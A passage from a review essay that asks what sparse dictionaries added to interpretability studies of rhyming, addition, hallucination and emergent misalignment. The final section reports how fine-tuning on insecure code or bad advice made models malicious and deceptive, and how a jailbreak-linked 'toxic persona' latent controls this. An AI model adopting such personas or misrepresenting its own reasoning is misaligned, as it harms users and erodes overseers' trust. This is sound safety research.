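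Different tools also make the two studies hard to compare. Lindsey and colleagues found the "rabbit" latents by working backwards from a particular completion. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for his transcoders, so he searched for latents whose decoder vectors pointed towards rhyming words. This search favours latents that make the model output a word immediately over latents that represent a word for later use. In one set-up, replacing the injected latent with another for the same rhyme raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline, though even the larger effect was a probability of only 0.009. Lindsey and colleagues do not state their steering strengths, which makes an exact comparison even harder.

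### Which parts were re-derived

Maar and colleagues, using averages, and Ma and Rui, using patching, both found the same use of the newline in Gemma 3 27B without a dictionary. There is less evidence that a model represents a specific word and not just a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night", which rhyme, they could change the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for particular words may require larger models. Among the later studies, only Hanna and Ameisen found a close equivalent of the step from "rabbit" to "like a", in short phrases, and they also used a dictionary.

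All four of these studies cite the rabbit result and were designed to test or extend it, so the researchers already knew to look at the end of the first line. Two of the papers also share an author with the original. Callum McDougall worked on the one by Maar and colleagues, and Emmanuel Ameisen worked on the one about Qwen-3. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, because its weights are not public.

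Even so, someone with access to the model could probably have found the newline effect without a dictionary. Patching requires two poems with different rhymes and a test of each token position. Nobody has to guess that the model represents the word "rabbit", and Ma and Rui needed only five pairs of prompts. The question was also already in the literature. The case for needing a dictionary is therefore weaker here than in the line-break study, where other methods had made little progress. Lindsey and colleagues don't report trying other methods on the couplet first. Their dictionary clearly added a readable account of the plan, with the candidate words named and a path from one of them to the wording of the line.

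## Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers had been studying how language models add for almost two years before Anthropic published an attribution graph of addition in March 2025. Addition is therefore a good test of what a dictionary contributes to a question already studied without one. The graph mostly matched the earlier results. The bigger surprise came when Anthropic's researchers read ordinary texts that activated one of the addition latents.

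### The graph for 36 + 59

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. To label the latents, the researchers recorded each one's activity at the equals sign on 10,000 prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They drew each latent's activity as a square "operand plot", with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A latent for "the first number is near 36" makes a band parallel to one side. A latent for "the sum is near 92" makes a diagonal band, because the sum is constant along a diagonal. A latent that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 makes a grid of 200 dots. Labels based on these plots are more reliable than most because the plots cover every sum of this kind, but they don't show what a latent does on other text.

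Two main paths lead to 95. The first estimates the size of the sum. Latents such as "add something near 57" feed a latent for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a latent for sums near 92. The second path works out the last digit. Latents for the final 6 and the final 9 feed a latent for adding numbers with those endings, which feeds a latent for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the middle latents in each path "lookup table" latents because they translate a pair of inputs into a property of the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to choose between them. Here, 95 is 3 away from 92, and 85 is 7 away.

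The researchers tested the paths by setting groups of latents to the negative of their original strength. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the latents for the final 9, it answered 91. Doubling the remaining digit would explain the 8 (9 + 9 = 18) but not the 1 (6 + 6 = 12), and the researchers warn against reading much into these numbers. The evidence that the paths are separate is good, but how the model arrives at a particular wrong digit is less clear.

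The lookup step has a mathematical explanation. Before the activation threshold, a latent's input is roughly a contribution u from the first number plus a contribution v from the second, so p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). It follows that

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = u(1)+v(4)+u(2)+v(3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

If a latent is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be too. The latent is then also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No latent can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the network needs an intermediate step. The same argument applies to simple neurons, but not to the gated neurons in Llama models, which multiply two such inputs together. Someone could have worked out on paper that an intermediate step was needed, but not that it would be a table of last digits.

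### The model's own explanation

The researchers also asked the model to answer in one word and then to explain how it got the answer. The model wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The graph for "95" in this conversation had the same latents as the graph for the shorter prompt.

The model's explanation is partly right, since looking up 6 and 9 resembles the first step of the school method. It differs mainly because the model seems to estimate the size of the sum instead of carrying the 1. Pruning the graph could have removed a carrying step, but the interventions support the size estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add through a separate process.

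This mismatch was expected, because earlier work had shown that models' written reasoning often misrepresents how they reach their answers. Finding it also didn't require a dictionary, since anyone who had worked out how an open model adds could have asked the model for an explanation and compared the two.

### Earlier accounts of addition

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan applied mechanistic interpretability to mathematical reasoning in language models, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of the input's effect on the answer passes through each component, to identify the components involved and how information flows between them. They did not identify how these components compute the answer.

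Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, took up that question in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They patched activations from one problem into another, for example from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =", and scored each component by its effect on the two answers:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')-P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

Here r is the original answer (158), r′ is the answer to the other problem (38), and the star marks probabilities after patching. If a patch raised the probability of 38 from 1% to 5% and lowered the probability of 158 from 80% to 40%, the score would be ½(4 + 1) = 2.5.

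The researchers found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity over pairs of numbers, a method that Anthropic later adopted for its latents. Many neurons followed simple rules, such as responding when a number is even or when the result lies between 150 and 180. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. When they silenced the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on problems to which that rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because many unrelated rules each make the right answer a little more likely.

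The parallel paths in Claude were therefore expected, since Nikankin and colleagues had described much the same thing in other models five months earlier, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledge. But the earlier list of rules doesn't include one for a pair of final digits, such as 6 and 9. It covers ranges, remainders and digit patterns in one number or the result, and cases where the two numbers are equal. The lookup step is therefore an unexpected detail. The graph also shows how the rules feed into each other. Nikankin and colleagues say that relying on rules people can recognise limits their analysis, which may be why they didn't find the lookup step.

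Other researchers described addition in terms of waves. A Fourier feature with period T stores a number n as the sine and cosine of 2πn/T, so a feature with period 10 tracks the last digit and one with period 2 tracks whether the number is even. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported that these features affect models' answers. Nikankin and colleagues object that the models had received extra training on arithmetic and that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) argued that models represent numbers digit by digit. Digit-by-digit representation fits the last-digit path well but does not by itself explain latents for sizes such as "near 57".

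Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed the most exact account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), a month before the Claude graph. They represented each number as a point on a helix, using nine values: the number itself, plus a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In one model, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combined the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, which later layers used to produce the answer. They called this the "Clock" algorithm because it adds angles, as in the earlier work on modular addition. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, which is where numbers ending in 5 are.

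In both the Clock and the graph, models handle the last digit and the overall size in parallel. But the Clock's Fourier features do not describe some of the graph's latents, such as those for numbers beginning with particular digits, like 95_. The two accounts also differ on how models compute the last digit. The Clock uses a rotation, which follows one rule for all pairs of digits, while the graph shows a lookup table that stores each pair separately.

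The dictionary may have created some of this second conflict. A transcoder might break one continuous rotation into many table entries, just as an SAE tends to spread latents around the weekday circle. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their latents may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

Results from Llama 3.1 8B make this more plausible. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition at layer 18 to only 28 neurons. These fall into groups with periods from 2 to 100, and the outputs of the neurons in a group add up to a vector that points to the answer. Silencing all 28 cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. There are 55 possible pairs of last digits, ignoring order, so these neurons can't be storing one pair each. Claude may work differently, but the claim that it has memorised the addition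 table for single digits needs more evidence than a sparse dictionary can provide.

### An addition latent in tables and citations

The lookup latent for 6 and 9 led to a finding with much less precedent. Many of the texts on which it was most active were not arithmetic problems, but when Lindsey and colleagues looked closely, they often found a hidden reason to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

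One text was a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 to 39 minutes. The latest had started at minute 6, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45. Another was a business table in which the monthly cost rose from $26,880 to $35,820. The researchers give the increase as $8,970, although the last two steps in the table are $8,940. The latent presumably helps with the thousands, since 26 plus about 9 is 35.

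The oddest examples were academic citations. One text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year. *Polymer* was founded in 1960 and publishes one volume per year, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this prediction contains five latents that also appear in plain sums. They combine with latents for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

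To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the lookup latent. This had little direct effect on the prediction but weakened the latents for the sum enough to change the predicted year. They then replaced it with a lookup latent for two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matches the latent's label, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, which is good evidence that the latent does the same job in the citation as in a plain sum.

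The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. On "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the latents for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9", but together with latents for the type of expression, they also activate latents that use the 9 to reach 27.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" doesn't explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it chooses what to add. It also doesn't report how often the latent is active on text with no hidden sum, and the published intervention covers only one citation.

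Researchers had already reported some reuse of arithmetic. According to the review in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), Lan and colleagues found in 2024 that one circuit handles both digits and Spanish number words, but this is the same task in a different notation. None of the earlier studies discussed here had suggested that a model dates journal articles by adding the volume number to a year, or that it uses the same latents for this as for plain sums. This finding seems unexpected, though narrow.

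### Other routes to the same finding

A probe for this behaviour would need citations labelled by the last digits of the volume number and of the year before the journal was founded. A library catalogue could supply the labels, but probably nobody would make them without already suspecting the answer. It would be easier to change the volume in a prompt from 36 to 37 and see whether the model predicts 1996. This could reveal the behaviour, but finding the shared mechanism would also require an intervention, such as patching activations from a plain sum into a citation. Someone reading citations in the training data might notice that volume numbers and years rise together, but would have little reason to connect this with how the model adds.

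A more promising route is to start with a component known to do arithmetic and see where else it matters. Gould and colleagues did something similar in *Successor Heads* (2023), which studied attention heads that move from one item in a sequence to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday. They checked whether one of these heads helped the model predict each next token in 128 random passages of 512 tokens. They found four distinct kinds of behaviour, so the head did more than move to the next item in a sequence.

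In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues could have checked how their addition neurons respond to ordinary text, but they tested them only on arithmetic prompts. A random sample of about 65,000 tokens might contain few suitable citations, so it would be better to search a larger collection for the texts that activate each neuron most strongly. Anthropic's researchers routinely do this for latents, which is how they came across the citations. Neurons might be harder to interpret because many are polysemantic, so a dictionary probably made the discovery easier. But the essential step was to examine the latent on ordinary text after finding that it was active during addition.

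Later work has made it less clear that a dictionary is needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as faithful to the model as circuits made of SAE latents. They also found neurons in an open Llama model that track the ones and tens digits in addition, though they already knew the Claude result. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise".

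Among studies of open models, the closest parallel to the reuse finding comes from Feucht and colleagues. They identified the neurons that matter for questions about months, weekdays and hours, and all but one were among the 28 they had found for plain addition. They also trained probes for Fourier features on ordinary sums and used them to steer the model's answers to these questions. They don't cite the Claude study, but they cite the line-break study from the same group, so they probably knew about the Claude result. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a small core of neurons shared by symbolic sums, code and word problems. Both teams chose in advance which tasks to compare, and all the tasks plainly call for arithmetic. Nobody appears to have tested whether an open model reuses its addition neurons to work out when a journal article was published.

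## How models decide that they do not know an answer

If someone asks a language model about a person it knows nothing about, the model can decline to answer or hallucinate, meaning make something up. Studies that used sparse dictionaries to examine this choice led to two separate claims: that models represent whether they recognise the subject of a question, and that a chatbot declines by default and answers only when recognising the subject overrides that default.

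### Latents for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an online database of facts. They had Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

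They then searched ready-made SAEs for latents that separated the two groups at the last token of the name. A latent's score for one type of entity, t, is the difference between how often it is active on unknown and on known examples:

$$s^{t} = f^{t}_{\mathrm{unknown}} - f^{t}_{\mathrm{known}}$$

A latent active on 70% of unknown songs and 10% of known ones would score 0.6 for songs. The researchers excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens, then chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They found a latent for known entities by reversing the subtraction. In the smaller model, the known-entity latent is active on "12 Angry Men" and the unknown-entity latent on "20 Angry Men".

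Google had trained these SAEs on the base model, which only continues text, but the latents also influenced the chat version. When the researchers steered the smaller chat model with the unknown-entity latent, it declined to answer almost all of a sample of questions about unknown entities. Removing the latent's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-entity latent made the model decline only slightly less often, but it led the model to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

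The latents also affect how the model recalls facts. Certain attention heads normally retrieve facts about an entity from its name. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity.

Ferrando and colleagues found the latents they describe as a discovery by searching with labels that an ordinary probe could have used. Templeton and colleagues searched for unsafe code in the same way.

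### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues, who cite that study, looked for the surrounding mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When the model continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it outputs "Pickleball". When it answers the same question as an assistant, it responds with an apology and a statement that it cannot find a record of him.

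In the attribution graph for the start of the apology, latents related to sport push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" latents outweighs them. The "can't answer" latents appear to be on by default, since they receive input from latents that are active on dialogues with an assistant in general. They also receive input from latents for unfamiliar names, which respond to the pieces of Batkin's name and to a general latent for first names. The model may therefore treat any name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

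The researchers then asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and traced the inputs to the "can't answer" latents, which were now weaker or inactive. Latents related to Jordan activated latents for known entities and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" latents. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer and known-entity latents in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the known-answer latents in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

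Most of the other interventions were also consistent with this account, but some were not. Activating the unfamiliar-name latents in the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline to answer. The researchers also had to use intervention strengths well above the latents' original activity to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

It is easy to confuse a default with an alarm that unfamiliar names set off. As a simplification, suppose that the total input to the "can't answer" latents is

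$$z = d + u - k$$

where d comes from the dialogue format, u from unfamiliar names and k from known entities and answers, and that the model declines when z is above a threshold θ. If declining is the default, d exceeds θ by itself. If there is an alarm, d is below θ and the model declines only when an unfamiliar name adds enough to it. Either way, the model declines for Batkin and answers for Jordan. The difference in z between the two prompts is also u + k either way, so a probe trained to separate known from unknown entities can't show which account is right. An attribution graph estimates these inputs separately, which is what the dictionary added here.

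The published interventions don't settle the matter. Activating the unfamiliar-name latents may have failed in the Jordan prompt because k was still large. Suppressing the known-answer latents lowers k, but these latents also seem to inhibit the unfamiliar-name latents, so u may have risen too. The arrows from the dialogue latents are good evidence that d is positive, but they don't show that d alone is enough. The four questions that Lindsey and colleagues describe are all about people, which is a narrow basis for a claim about questions in general.

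### A false paper by Andrej Karpathy

Lindsey and colleagues used the same latents to explain a hallucination. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of the research team.

None of the known-answer latents from the Jordan prompt were active for Batson, and activating them made the model hallucinate. For Karpathy, several known-answer and known-entity latents were already weakly active and inhibiting the "can't answer" latents. When the researchers suppressed these known-answer and known-entity latents strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Their explanation is that recognising Karpathy's name had stopped the model from declining, even though it didn't have the answer.

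Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this a misfire, which can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That description does not quite fit the example, because the model would need to know Karpathy's field to make a plausible guess like a famous deep learning paper. It seems to have known a good deal about him but not this particular fact, so the latents may track familiarity with a subject better than knowledge of an answer.

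There is some evidence that models represent the second kind of knowledge too. Ferrando and colleagues took the questions that an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had tried to answer, and looked for latents whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. The best one is active on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. (This is the chance that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other, so guessing gives 0.5.)

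The Karpathy interventions are good evidence about one answer, but they don't show what proportion of hallucinations arise this way. A model could also have other reasons for making mistakes about subjects it knows well, such as confusing two similar facts.

### What earlier work had shown

Before these studies, it was well established that models represent something about their own knowledge. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues with finding in 2022 that language models broadly represent calibrated uncertainty about what they know. (Uncertainty is calibrated if, for example, answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.) In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used activations to detect false statements. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Gottesman and Geva had also linked how well probes perform on a model's representations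 of entities to how accurately the model answers questions about those entities.

The recognition claim was therefore expected. It was a small surprise that one latent works for players, films, cities and songs, although the selection procedure favoured such latents.

The closest precedent for the default claim is *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a task, such as answering questions. Kang and colleagues proposed that when the training questions require facts the model lacks, it learns one response that does reasonably well on all of them:

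$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \mathrm{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here s_i is the training signal for question i, and P is the same distribution over answers for every question. The model should then default to P when it is later given unfamiliar questions.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B. In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards the same split. In another experiment, the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels regardless of familiarity, familiarity did not affect how often the model gave that reply.

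Rewards had a similar effect. The researchers gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scores ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75 on average. When declining also scored −3, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, it learned to decline.

A year before the Claude study, Kang and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning can make "I don't know" a fallback response. But they did not look inside the model, and their results would fit either a default or an alarm. The new proposal in the Claude study is that the reluctance to answer is on for questions in general and that recognition inhibits it. Anthropic called the result "counter-intuitive", which suggests that it surprised the researchers. This detail counts as unexpected, although the interventions do not clearly rule out an alarm.

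### Tests on open models

Steering can push a latent far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text, and the model's behavior may then reveal little about how it normally works. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore retested Ferrando and colleagues' latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They reproduced the original result, with steering on the unknown-entity latent raising the rate of declining to answer about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But when they set the latent's value at the entity's name to near the top of its natural range, the rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −1.2 to 4.2. A value far outside the range raised it by 12 points.

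They also matched questions about known entities with questions about unknown ones and swapped values between them. They measured each effect as a share of the natural gap in declining between the two groups. For a swap into questions about known entities, this is

$$\rho = \frac{Y(\text{known entity, unknown value}) - Y(\text{known entity})}{Y(\text{unknown entity}) - Y(\text{known entity})}$$

where Y is the rate of declining. A share of 100% would mean that the model declined as often as it does for entities it really doesn't know. The researchers ran the same tests on an average-difference direction, computed from known and unknown entities without a dictionary.

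| What they swapped | Model | Share of gap reproduced in known entities | Share of gap removed in unknown entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average-difference direction | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average-difference direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

The intervals for both latents include zero. The latents do track recognition, with AUROCs on held-out entities of 0.87 for the known-entity latent and 0.75 for the unknown-entity latent, but neither latent alone seems to have much effect on whether Gemma declines to answer. In a separate experiment on the same model, Galeone and colleagues amplified another latent for unrecognised names up to 50 times, and the model did not decline more often.

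The results for the average-difference direction are harder to interpret. Llama usually declined to answer when a known entity received the unknown value, but giving unknown entities the known value barely reduced how often it declined, perhaps because other tokens or layers carry the same information. Both swaps should have had an effect whether declining is the default or is triggered by an alarm, so the results favour neither explanation.

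Models may also decline through a more general mechanism than one for missing knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared requests that models decline because they lack the information, such as a fictional person's phone number, with requests they decline for safety, such as a real person's private number. The researchers paired each request with a similar one that the model would answer, and used the differences to compute a direction for each kind of refusal. In six open models, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached 0.70 to 0.79 at the best layer. A probe trained on safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was much worse at identifying safety refusals. This fits a shared tendency to decline, but comparing declined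 with answered requests can't show whether that tendency is on by default.

A more direct test would take a question the model answers correctly and replace the model's representation of the subject with a neutral one, so that u and k are both close to zero. The model should then decline if d is enough by itself, and guess if declining also requires a high u. The test requires only activation patching, but none of these studies of open models ran it.

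Refusal rates are cruder evidence, but they suggest that any default reluctance to answer varies a great deal. Galeone and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and it made up answers about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe could separate the invented entities from real ones perfectly. The invented names were easy to spot, since the length of a name's input vector alone gave 83% accuracy before the model had processed anything. The model would probably have declined more often if it had a strong default reluctance that only recognition could switch off.

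*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger difference between models. Llama 3.2 3B declined to answer 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, while a Qwen3 model declined only 1.7%. Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the gap arose because developers trained the models to respond differently to questions the models could not answer. Differences in what the models know are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

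## What changed inside a model after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects that don't appear in the fine-tuning data. To find out why, researchers can run the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning and see which latents have become more active, a technique called model diffing. They rank the latents by the size of the change, so they can get a list of candidates without first naming a concept. They still choose the text, the dictionary and how far down the list to look.

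### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers, who had not used a dictionary to find this behavior, named it emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model that was rewarded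 for wrong answers but had no examples to copy. A reward carries much less information than an example, so the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something the model already represented.

### The toxic persona latent

To look for it, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o. They then ran the chat model on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning, and computed the change in each latent's average strength:

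$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{before}}$$

They averaged this over nine misaligned models and numbered the latents by rank. Next, they added each of the top 1,000 to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength. They then took the 40 that produced the most misalignment and retested each at 15 strengths, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. They kept the ten latents that controlled misalignment best.

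The strongest of these was latent 10. Nine latents had increased more but had less effect on misalignment. In web text, latent 10 is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as two wartime airmen laughing about firing into mansions. In chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. It responds especially to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without morals. Its activity distinguished these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. When the researchers strengthened the latent, GPT-4o gave answers like a comic villain's, such as a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives when offered a single wish. They called it the "toxic persona" latent, and this label has better support than most because several kinds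 of evidence agree.

Weakening the latent made the misaligned models behave better. Strengthening it in the original model made that model better at predicting the bad advice in the training data and usually worse at predicting good advice, which suggests why fine-tuning would strengthen it. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice amplifies the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

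*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one latent for a harmful jailbreak persona made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. But most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no apparent connection with alignment, and a latent's rank did not predict the effect of strengthening it.

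The researchers therefore picked about 30 candidates per model by hand, favouring themes from earlier papers, such as jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. About a fifth of these caused emergent misalignment. In three of the models, the selected latents produced average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for latents drawn at random from the same 200. Selecting by theme helped, but it also made the researchers unlikely to find a different explanation in this replication.

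Ranking latents only by how much they increase may also miss part of the mechanism. Vetter and colleagues found that latents for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity had weakened, and that strengthening some of them reduced misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by restraining selected latents during fine-tuning. The method worked better when it restrained both latents that normally rise and those that normally fall.

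### Detecting misalignment early

Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the change in latent 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is less impressive because they had chosen the latent partly for its increase in many of the same models.

Their experiments with mixed training data are more informative. Latent 10 became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when bad data made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The latent also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions but had become more deceptive in other evaluations. The latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written text, though some of these models gave malicious, garbled answers.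 The researchers think those answers probably have a different cause.

In these tests, the researchers already knew which latent to watch. To see whether they could have found it without knowing about the misbehaviour, they ranked the latents again using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and three latents for sarcasm came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone reading the latents in order, at one per minute, would reach all four in a little over an hour, but would have to recognise that they mattered without a set of questions to test them on. Two of the ten latents that best controlled misalignment were not in the top 1,000.

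Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. The fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour was obvious, unlike in audits where someone has planted a hidden objective.

### Did anyone already suspect a persona?

The persona explanation had a close precedent. Wang and colleagues report that Joshi and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models learn a mixture of personas from pretraining text. Joshi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a model on some facts could make it more truthful about unrelated ones, as if it had moved towards a generally truthful persona. Emergent misalignment looks like the same process in the opposite direction. Researchers had known since at least 2023 that telling a chatbot to play a different character could get around its safety training.

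A change of persona was therefore already a possible explanation when Betley and colleagues reported the behaviour, so the toxic persona latent is best classed as settling an open question. An unexpected detail was that six of the ten latents that best controlled misalignment related to sarcasm, three directly and three more loosely. The six included one for sarcastic bad advice and one for descriptions of "what not to do".

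A careful reader of the models' outputs would have had good reason to test for personas and sarcasm. The o3-mini models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" in their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more satirical or absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice. However, these outputs could not show which internal directions control the behaviour.

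The explanation is also incomplete. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those most strongly activating the latents that cause misalignment, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did, so the wording or the question-and-answer format must matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) similarly reports that the behaviour is brittle and depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

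### Directions computed from averages

Soligo and colleagues found a direction for emergent misalignment at about the same time without using a dictionary. They took the average difference between a misaligned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Finding the direction required only answers sorted by whether they were misaligned, with no theory about personas. But the direction comes without a description. It may also partly reflect the content or style of the answers, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) acknowledges of a similar direction.

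The misalignment direction may also be less general than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues' directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. But it also describes a test on another open model, Olmo 3.1 32B, that had been trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment, while removing a direction found in a copy trained on insecure code increased it.

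Wang and colleagues found that their insecure-code model had the most distinctive pattern of activity across the ten latents. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm latents, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate an understatement latent. The dictionary revealed differences that a single average direction would not.

Chen and colleagues began with a named trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that a "persona vector" can be built from just a plain-language description of the trait. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait or suppress it, then take the difference between the average activations in the two cases. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and used them to predict and control the personality changes caused by fine-tuning.

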